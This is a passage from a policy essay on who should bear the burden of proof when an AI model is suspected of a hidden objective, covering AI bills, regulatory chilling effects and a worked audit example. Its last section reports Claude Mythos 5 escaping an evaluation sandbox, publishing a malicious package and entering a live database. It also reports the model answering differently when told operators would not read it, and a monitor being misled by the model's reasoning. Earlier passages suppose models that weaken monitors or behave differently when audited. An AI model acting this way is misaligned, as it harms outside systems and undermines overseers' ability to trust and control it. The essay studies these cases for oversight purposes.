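The proposed AI Liability Directive might have closed part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims over discrimination and some financial losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had shown fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025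 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Even so, the withdrawn directive would have helped claimants more with a planted loyalty than with an accidental one. An objective that arose in training despite reasonable care might be nobody's fault, and if the claimant cannot point to anything the developer did wrong, the court has no fault to link to the output.

### The American bills

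In the United States the debate is mainly about releasing models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill. The four bills differ in what happens to a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous.

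| Bill | What somebody has to show | Who loses if nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The developer on the standards, the government on a block |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government needs grounds to block a model, with no binding federal standards | The government |
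| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must convince a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The government |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the 2023 post. It would create a licensing system in which independent organisations check the models. An undecided regulator could withhold approval, as EPA could with Volkswagen's 2016 cars. The weight of the burden would depend on what the regulator had to find before approving a model. It could never approve one if it had to find that no hidden objective existed, but if it only had to find that the developer had completed a list of tests, a model whose hidden objective had a narrow trigger could pass.

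The First Amendment may limit how far Congress can go in making developers prove safety. Courts have not settled whether it protects the release of a model as speech. If it does, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and the government would probably have to justify each refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law, holding that the censor had to go to court and prove a film was unprotected, rather than leave the cinema owner to prove that it was protected. Under that precedent, a licensing law could require developers to submit evidence, but might not be able to make them bear the burden of persuasion.

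Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the resulting draft the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The government would then have much of the access that was decisive in Anthropic's first blind audit, and would not have to rely on what the developer chose to report.

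The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model acted on an objective that arose in training, the injured party would not have to show that anyone intended the objective, which is the most difficult question. They would still have to show what the model did and that it caused the harm. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

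Revisions to the FRONTIER Act since July give the government a stronger role. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the earlier version left developers to decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model, and that the private market for checking them would take years to set up. In September ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The revised bill lets the government block a model but still sets no binding federal standards, so a developer has no specific level of safety to prove.

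### The bill Anthropic circulated

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

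Only a federal court could issue a blocking order, and the Commerce Department would have to bring the case and persuade the judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public (C_w in the error-cost formula). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (C_m).

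The word "imminent" would cause the most trouble in a case about a hidden objective. Suppose auditors find that a model deliberately weakens safety monitors in some circumstances, but cannot tell what triggers the behaviour. They would have good evidence of danger without knowing when to expect it. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A dormant objective could meet that definition more easily.

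Neither definition covers most secret loyalties. The FRONTIER text refers to harm from a single incident, but a model that slightly favours one politician in millions of conversations may never cause an incident that anyone can identify. A law focused on catastrophes would leave such a model to consumer protection or election law, if any law applied to it.

The department would also have limited evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on what they found. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If an evaluator finds nothing, the department has nothing to take to court, so a developer would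 have little reason to hire a good one.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he called the power to halt a model substantial and said it needed to be protected against abuse. Cimino accepted that the bar for using this power could not be so high that the government never used it when it needed to.

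Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with an advanced model may be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the other side. He would have the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, using a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge in court.

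Anthropic has reason to fear abuse of such a power after its dispute with the Pentagon. The government would have had a much harder time if judges in Washington had decided that case without deference. But the draft would have applied to every developer, so it would have protected those with dangerous models as well as those targeted by a vindictive official.

The length of a block makes a difference to how much evidence the government should need. Suppose that keeping a clean model off the market costs $10 million a day and that missing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. A two-week hold costs $140 million, and the formula gives a threshold of

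0.14 / (0.14 + 100) ≈ 0.14%.

The threshold for a year's ban, which costs $3.65 billion, is about 3.5%. A court could therefore allow a short hold on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for a long one. This works only if investigators can learn something in two weeks. If they would find only half of the dangerous objectives in that time, the threshold for the hold roughly doubles, and if they would find none, the hold only postpones the decision.

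### What already applies

The federal government has already acted without a new statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), this was an unprecedented use of export control law and raised questions about whether the government has that power. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively writing the administration's current approach into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

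Several states already require developers to disclose information, though not to prove that a model is safe. One of these requirements bears directly on hidden objectives. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that state laws count it as a safety incident when a model deceptively evades its developer's controls, while a federal draft from June 2026 did not. California's law covers such deception when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

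A report of such an incident could help an accuser make the first showing, which is hard for outsiders. But a developer can report only the deception it notices, so one that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on incident reporting, disclosure and outside evaluation. After the criticism, Cimino said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

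## Whether proof requirements kept useful products from being adopted

A law that makes developers prove their models safe will block some models that have nothing wrong with them. Some developers will give up before a regulator decides anything, because the proof would cost more than the model could earn. Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when people give up lawful and useful activity because of the cost or risk of having to defend it. This differs from an outright exclusion, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, because nobody orders anyone to stop. In the error-cost formula, the chilling effect adds to C_w, the cost of wrongly blocking a clean system. It is easy to overlook because regulators have no record of products that were never submitted.

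Critics say proof requirements have kept useful products from being adopted in medicine, hiring and lending. Their evidence is fairly strong for medicine and weak for hiring, and for lending it still consists almost entirely of predictions.

### What would show a chilling effect

A critic of a proof requirement has to show that good products disappeared, not just that the number on sale fell, because a rule against bad products ought to reduce that number. The critic also needs a credible comparison, such as a similar country without the rule, because the number might have fallen anyway.

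A little arithmetic shows who gives up. Let V be what a company expects to earn from a good product once it is on sale, q the chance that a good product passes the test, and K the cost of trying. The company gives up when

q × V < K.

Suppose a product would earn $30 million if it passed and has an 80% chance of passing, so its expected earnings are $24 million. The company will go ahead if the proof costs $5 million but drop the product if it costs $25 million, and the public will then lose a useful product that no regulator rejected. Products with small markets are dropped first, whether or not they are risky.

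### Medicines after 1962

From 1938, American drug makers had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a new drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the law's effect in 1973. These are his averages for the number of new drugs introduced each year:

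| Years | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

A *new chemical entity* is a drug containing a single chemical that nobody had sold before. The other column is mostly new combinations of existing drugs.

To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law, Peltzman built a model that closely tracked the number before 1962 and used it to predict the number afterwards, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the FDA. The model predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, and companies introduced 16. He then found that consumers lost substantially more when effective drugs stayed off the market than they gained when ineffective ones did. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago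 credits him with pioneering this kind of comparison.

His figures allow a rough check on whether the missing drugs were effective. If the law had stopped only ineffective drugs, then 25 of the 41 predicted each year, or 61%, would have been ineffective. The true share was probably lower. The 1962 law also led the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. At that rate, about 28 of the 41 would have worked, so at least 12 of the 25 missing each year would have been effective.

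That review is also the best argument for the law, because it found about a thousand products that people had been buying for no benefit. Some effective drugs also add little to what is already available, so patients lose little if, for example, the fifth version of a sedative never appears.

Peltzman's forecast is easier to challenge. The number of new combinations fell by about a third between 1955–58 and 1959–62, mostly before the law existed. The number of new chemical entities held up better, but it had reached a record of more than 50 a year at the end of the 1950s. The average of 44 a year for 1959–62 suggests it was already falling too. If companies were running out of promising chemicals, a model fitted to the good years would have predicted too many new drugs.

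Britain provides a comparison that does not depend on a forecast. Its regulators began screening new drugs for safety in 1964 but did not require evidence of efficacy until 1971. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced relative to its research spending. Over the 1960s this ratio fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. A sixfold fall is a threefold fall followed by a halving, so the American law may have halved the number of new drugs. If so, companies would have introduced about 32 new chemical entities a year without the law, not 41. If 31% of those 32 were ineffective, about six effective drugs were missing each year, half the first estimate.

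The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, but the FDA approved none of them in those years. The FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975, both after long delays. The article credits new managers at the FDA's heart and kidney division with clearing a backlog of blood-pressure drugs, which brought the American supply closer to that of other countries. The law had not changed, so some of the loss came from how that office worked rather than from the duty to prove efficacy.

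Overall, this is good evidence that the 1962 law kept some effective drugs from patients, at least for a time. The number of drugs is much less certain, and so is Peltzman's conclusion that the losses outweighed the savings, because it depends heavily on his forecast.

Later evidence mostly concerns other barriers. *Peltzman Revisited* examines two occasions when the government made approval easier. After a 2017 law reduced the barriers to making generic drugs (copies of existing medicines), more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper finds that easier entry for generics discourages companies from inventing new drugs, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from the reduced innovation. It also credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. The makers of the Covid vaccines still had to prove efficacy by testing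 them on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the gain came from a faster process.

### Ability tests after *Griggs*

Trade surveys from the mid-1970s reported that many companies had cut back on testing after *Griggs* made employers justify tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants. This is weak evidence that the ruling discouraged testing, because the surveys had no comparison group. A better study would have compared large employers with those too small for Title VII to cover.

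The surveys also don't show that the abandoned tests were any good. The ruling was meant to get rid of poor tests like Duke Power's. But psychologists have found that ability tests predict performance in many jobs, though they disagree about how well, so some employers probably gave up useful information. Others may have replaced a test with an interview that was harder to challenge and no fairer.

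Employers also had trouble finding out what would count as proof, because federal agencies disagreed about how to validate a test until they adopted common guidelines in 1978. Even an employer willing to pay for a study could therefore drop a good test because nobody could say what evidence would be enough.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a discrimination claim. The employer therefore has something like a burden of production,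 but does not have to persuade anyone that the tool is fair.

Few employers have published audit results or notices to applicants. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies about two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 116 audits by early November 2024, after a search they describe as extremely difficult.

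Employers that published nothing may have stopped using their tools, decided that the law did not apply to them, or broken it. Only the first would be a chilling effect. In the student study, 18 of the 391 employers (4.6%) published reports, but nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, so the compliance rate could be much higher.

An employer can easily conclude that it is exempt. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A recruiter who gives the score and an interview equal weight is not covered. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and do not have to report that decision. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, drafters narrowed the law's scope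 late in the process. SHRM quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, calling the law "absolutely toothless" because employers have so much discretion.

A state audit also provides direct evidence of non-compliance. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. A summary of the audit reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), a local blog, adds that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. The city has promised to improve,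 according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 cases are only possible violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical. Even so, exemption and non-compliance together could explain most of the missing disclosures, and none of these counts shows that any employer stopped using a tool. Few employers had much reason to stop, since the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation and the city rarely found violations.

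To find out whether the law discouraged employers from using hiring tools, researchers would have to measure how many employers use them in New York and in a comparable city. Suppose the share fell from 60% to 50% in New York after July 2023 but rose from 60% to 65% in Chicago. New York would then be 15 percentage points below where it would have been if it had followed Chicago's trend, and the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to find out whether the abandoned tools had chosen employees well.

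### Lending without an effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, indicated that discrimination could include disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender might therefore have to justify a policy with unequal effects, much as an employer would under *Griggs*. Lenders did not need approval before using a lending model, and the need to justify it arose only if a regulator or an applicant objected.

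The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, ended this on 21 July 2026. Its main reason, given in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is that the Act lacks wording about effects like that in the employment and housing statutes. Lenders still break the law if they deliberately use a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex.

The agency also worried that lenders had avoided innovative or cheaper methods because they could not tell how these would affect protected groups, and that liability might discourage them from using AI to lend to more people. It expects lenders to experiment more with automated lending decisions and new sources of data under the new rule. They could also spend less on testing models for disparities, documenting why a policy is necessary and evaluating alternatives. The second and third stages of a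 disparate impact case give lenders a reason to do this work.

The CFPB offers very little evidence that lenders had held back. It estimated that adjusting to the change would cost a lender at most $5,600 to $9,600, a range it borrowed from another lending rule, but it was "unaware of any data" for reliably estimating the savings. Several commenters on the proposal said that liability deterred new policies. One anonymous commenter submitted data meant to show that liability had worsened access to credit for the groups it was supposed to protect. The CFPB mentions the data without endorsing them.

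Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, though that does not show it was mistaken. Some opponents denied that liability stifles innovation. Others argued that liability matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. They also pointed out that the agency had given no example of a lender taking race into account to avoid liability.

Some commenters on the industry's side doubted that the CFPB's rule would change much. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, and some states have their own laws, so banks would need to keep checking their models. The CFPB accepts that these laws limit the rule's benefits. Other commenters warned that conflicting state and federal rules might make cautious lenders lend less, especially small rural banks, in which case removing a burden of proof could also discourage some lending.

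The states have become the main source of that conflict. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), but state enforcement continues. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule. The association says the rule pushes its members towards race-conscious choices.

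The federal rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed a suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 counts it as the second challenge (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

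In support of the suit, Rouzer cites figures showing that lenders turn down mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size. These figures are evidence of a continuing problem, but they do not show whether liability kept lenders from adopting better models. He also cites a more relevant study, which estimates that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more a year if they offered Black customers the same access to their products as white customers. If that is right, a duty to look for less discriminatory models could lead lenders to customers they had overlooked. But the estimate also suggests that nearly fifty years of the effects test had not been enough to make lenders look for such models.

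It is too early to measure what lenders have done since July. The mortgage data for 2026 will not come out until 2027, and mortgages are a poor test anyway because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. Car loans, credit cards and business loans would be better tests. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business as well as consumer credit. Lenders generally may not ask applicants for those loans about their race, however, so researchers would have to estimate it from names and addresses. They could compare lenders' use of new models in New Jersey, if its rule survives, with their use in similar states without one.

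### Separating the burden from delay, vagueness and cost

A company may drop a useful product because the burden of persuasion puts it at risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive. It may also drop the product because proof is expensive or slow to produce, or because it is unclear what counts as proof, but these problems don't come from the burden of persuasion itself.

In the formula, K is the cost of compliance. By 1976, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. A drug that would earn $20 million could have been worth developing in 1960 but not in 1976, even if approval was certain. Some of the increase came from inflation and more complicated science rather than the 1962 law.

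Delay reduces V, because a company has to wait longer for its money and loses years of patent protection. It can also make drugs look lost when they are only late. Over the same period, development times rose from a couple of years to most of a decade. Suppose they grew steadily from two years to eight between 1962 and 1976. The drugs that arrived in those 14 years would be the ones that companies had started in the eight years from 1960 to 1968. New drugs would therefore have arrived at

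8/14 ≈ 57%

of the old rate, or about 23 a year when Peltzman's model predicted 41, without any company abandoning a single drug. On these assumptions delay explains 18 of the 25 missing drugs. But the number should have recovered once development times stopped growing, and in the 1980s the FDA still approved only a little over 20 a year. Delay was probably a large part of the early fall, then, and less of the lasting one.

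Vague rules make q hard to estimate. Before 1978, the employer who could not find out how to validate a test had this problem, and a lender who cannot tell which state's rule a court will uphold has it now. The vagueness of New York's law has the opposite effect, because an employer in doubt can decide that it is exempt and carry on.

The burden of persuasion lowers q even when the rules are clear and the regulator is quick. For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful trials before it approved a drug. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, an effective drug passes both

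0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of the time. More than a third of effective drugs would fail at the first attempt, simply because the maker loses when a trial is inconclusive. Larger trials would reduce that share but increase K. A drug maker can at least work out these odds in advance. An AI developer asked to prove that a clean model has no hidden objective cannot, because nobody has designed the trial.

A regulator can reduce delays by hiring more reviewers or publishing a clear standard, without accepting weaker proof. The delay in approving blood-pressure drugs ended that way. The losses caused by the burden of persuasion are harder to avoid, because reducing them means approving more bad products or paying for better tests.

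Proof can also increase V by giving buyers a reason to trust the product. The economic historian Marc Law notes that people often cannot tell whether they have been cheated when they buy a food or drug, and that competition may not solve this. If 70% of drugs work and a working drug is worth $100 to a patient, someone who cannot tell which drugs work should pay no more than $70. Proof lets the maker of a working drug charge up to $100, so the maker gains if the proof costs less than $30 per patient. But Law also describes the long-standing argument that established companies seek regulation to keep newcomers out. A large company may welcome a proof requirement that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

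In one example from lending, Upstart adopted a new kind of model, which used machine learning to assess borrowers, while the effects test was in force, and had evidence that the model was useful. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a letter saying that its staff did not intend to take action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart tested the model for disparities and reported the results. In 2019 the agency announced that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower, and that the tests had found no disparities needing further analysis. However, the comparison with a traditional model came from Upstart's own simulations, and the letter reduced the company's legal risk as well as requiring the tests. Upstart might have been less willing to do the testing without that protection.

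## Applying the three stages to an audit of an AI system

Upstart could promise to test its lending model for disparities because people knew what a disparity was and how to measure one. A developer accused of a hidden objective has no comparable test to offer. Discrimination law still suggests how to divide the burden of proof, because courts ask each side for something it can plausibly supply. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes much the same three steps (a first showing, a justification and a less harmful alternative) in employment, housing and credit law. Nobody appears to have proposed these steps for hidden objectives, so the procedure below is an analogy rather than existing law.

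Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant to compare bids and recommend suppliers for its hospitals. A competitor of Brenner, a company that makes infusion pumps, suspects that the assistant secretly favours Brenner. The ministry puts the cost of using a model with a hidden objective at $990 million and the cost of wrongly rejecting a clean one at $10 million, so the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 1%. Its officials guess that one model in a hundred has a hidden objective.

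### What counts as a first showing

The competitor can start by giving the assistant pairs of bids, then swapping the companies' names and running them again. If the assistant prefers whichever pump has Brenner's name on it, the pump's quality cannot be the reason. Kim and Eisler defend this kind of testing for algorithms that always give the same output for the same input. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so the competitor would have to run each pair many times.

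It should also have to name Brenner before it runs the test. If it tried 20 suppliers instead, and the test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing favouritism towards each, the chance of at least one false result would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A competitor that came across Brenner in this way should have to repeat the result on fresh bids.

Evidence that the assistant behaves differently when observed could also support a first showing. For example, it might treat all suppliers alike when its instructions mention an audit but favour Brenner when they don't. That would be more suspicious than constant favouritism, which could easily come from unbalanced training data. But the difference should count only if it benefits somebody or conceals a harm.

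Evidence from inside the developer could be stronger still. If the training data contained 3,000 invented conversations praising Brenner's pumps, and nobody could say who had added them, the developer would have a lot to explain. Evidence from the model's internal activity would usually be weaker. For example, a feature that activates whenever Brenner's name appears may show only that the model recognises the name.

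Outsiders rarely have either kind of evidence, and for a loyalty with a narrow trigger they may have none. Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box methods on their models, from direct questioning to automated auditing, with five levels of help for the auditor, and the loyalty could still go undetected. For a purchase this important, the ministry should therefore commission an audit itself rather than wait for someone to make an accusation.

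Suppose its auditor catches 70% of models with a hidden objective and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (Measured detection rates vary widely with the tools and the model.) The results are easiest to follow as counts of 10,000 models:

| | Hidden objective | Clean | Share with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Audit finds nothing | 30 | 9,405 | 0.3% |
| Audit flags the model | 70 | 495 | 12.4% |
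| Flagged, and the explanation holds up | 14 | 396 | 3.4% |
| Flagged, and the explanation fails | 56 | 99 | 36.1% |

The auditor flags the assistant, which raises the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to 12.4%. About seven in eight flagged models are clean, so the ministry has no grounds to accuse the developer of wrongdoing. But 12.4% is far above the threshold, so the developer has to respond to the flag.

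### What the developer owes in reply

The developer says that its training data happened to include thousands of pages of Brenner's manuals, which left the assistant more confident about Brenner's pumps than about other companies'. This may be true, but a developer that had planted the loyalty could say the same thing. If guilty and innocent developers would give this explanation equally often, the explanation leaves the probability at 12.4%. A burden of production like the one in *Burdine* is useful only because it commits the developer to a reason that somebody can test.

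This explanation can be tested. If the manuals caused the favouritism, the assistant should also favour other companies whose manuals it read in bulk, and a copy trained without Brenner's manuals should treat Brenner like any other company. Suppose that such explanations hold up for 80% of clean models and 20% of models with a hidden objective. An explanation that holds up then lowers the probability of a hidden objective to 3.4%, and one that fails raises it to 36.1%.

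The auditor's flag was 14 times as likely for a model with a hidden objective as for a clean one (70% against 5%). The ministry started exactly at its threshold of 1%, so to get back down to it, the developer would need an explanation that cancels the flag completely. That explanation would have to be 14 times as likely to hold up for a clean model as for one with a hidden objective. Few explanations could hold up for, say, 98% of clean models and only 7% of the others.

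It would be reasonable to require the developer to prove its explanation on the ordinary civil standard, without requiring proof that the model has no hidden objective. An employer defending a test under *Griggs* has a similarly limited burden.

The tests need more access than an auditor normally gets. After OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR described what a proper investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside researchers would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see what changed, which is how the ministry would check the story about the manuals. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months,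 and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. A ministry could use a narrower investigation to decide whether to pause a purchase.

### Looking for a safer model

At 3.4%, the assistant is still above the threshold even though its developer gave a good explanation. The decision now depends on whether the ministry can get most of the benefit with less risk.

The developer might offer last year's version, a copy retrained without the manuals, or the same assistant with the suppliers' names removed from every bid. Removing the names would be easy and should defeat a loyalty triggered by Brenner's name, but not one triggered by the technical description of its pumps.

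Last year's version may have the same flaw. Of the 410 models whose explanations held up, 14 have a hidden objective. If half of those 14 already had it a year earlier, the chance that last year's version has it is 7 in 410, or 1.7%, which is still too high. An audit of that version that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if all 14 had it a year earlier, the same result lowers the chance only to 1.1%, and the ministry should reject both versions. (The calculation assumes that the auditor's mistakes on the two versions are unrelated, and that last year's version has no hidden objective of its own.)

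In the more hopeful case, switching is worth up to

(3.4% − 0.5%) × $990 million ≈ $28 million.

If installing the older version costs $2 million, the ministry can accept a fair amount of lost performance before the switch stops being worthwhile. This test is more flexible than asking whether the alternative is "equally effective".

The developer should search for alternative versions of the assistant. In discrimination law, the claimant usually has to find the alternative. King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, concluded that this had not led employers to adopt alternatives, and that even well-meaning employers held back because the law also forbids reverse discrimination. A developer has no such legal reason to hold back. The competitor is also worse placed than most claimants, since it cannot retrain the assistant or obtain versions that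 the developer never released. The developer could list the versions it has, report how each did in the audit and explain its choice, much as Black and colleagues would have firms do with less discriminatory models. The competitor could still suggest other versions.

Developers sometimes take this step without a legal duty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The alternative to a suspect model can therefore be a corrected version under closer supervision, though here OpenAI alone decided when the correction was good enough.

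### When the starting guess is wrong

All of these results start from the guess that one model in a hundred has a hidden objective. With the same auditor and the same explanation, other guesses give quite different answers:

| Starting guess | Audit finds nothing | Audit flags the model | Flagged, and the explanation holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
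| 1% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 42.4% | 15.6% |

If the right starting guess is 0.05%, even a flagged model is below the 1% threshold, and the developer need not answer. At 0.1%, the developer has to answer, but a good explanation is enough. At 5%, the ministry should reject a model even if the audit finds nothing. The explanation is enough by itself when the starting guess is below about 0.29%, and an audit that finds nothing is enough only when the guess is below about 3.1%.

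The developer will argue for a low figure and the competitor for a high one, and neither has much evidence. Officials could limit the dispute by choosing the figure before they know whose model is under suspicion, as the EPA sets its emission limits before it tests a car. They could also set a lower figure for developers that keep complete records of their training data and of everyone with access to the training process. An innocent developer would then benefit from keeping those records, even if it never had to show them to anyone.

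### How Anthropic answered a first showing

Explaining a model's conduct is hard, even for the company that made it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, for example, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

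In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

This would be a good first showing that the model had an undisclosed objective. Anthropic first answered that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. If the company had only needed to produce a reason, that answer could have been enough.

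But that reason implied that the model would stop if it saw it was on the real internet. Anthropic tested this for the assessment it published in September by restarting Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading the package and adding signs that the network was real. The model became much more likely to say that its target might be real (about 88% of the time, up from 11%), but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. Only a line stating outright that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

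The researchers also showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly treated its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers paused the incident and asked whether the model might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider that effect large, but a difference between what a model says when it is told operators won't read its answer and what it says otherwise could support a first showing.

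Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. One of its monitors made a similar mistake. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless. A reviewer should probably look at what a model did before reading anyone's explanation of why, including the model's.

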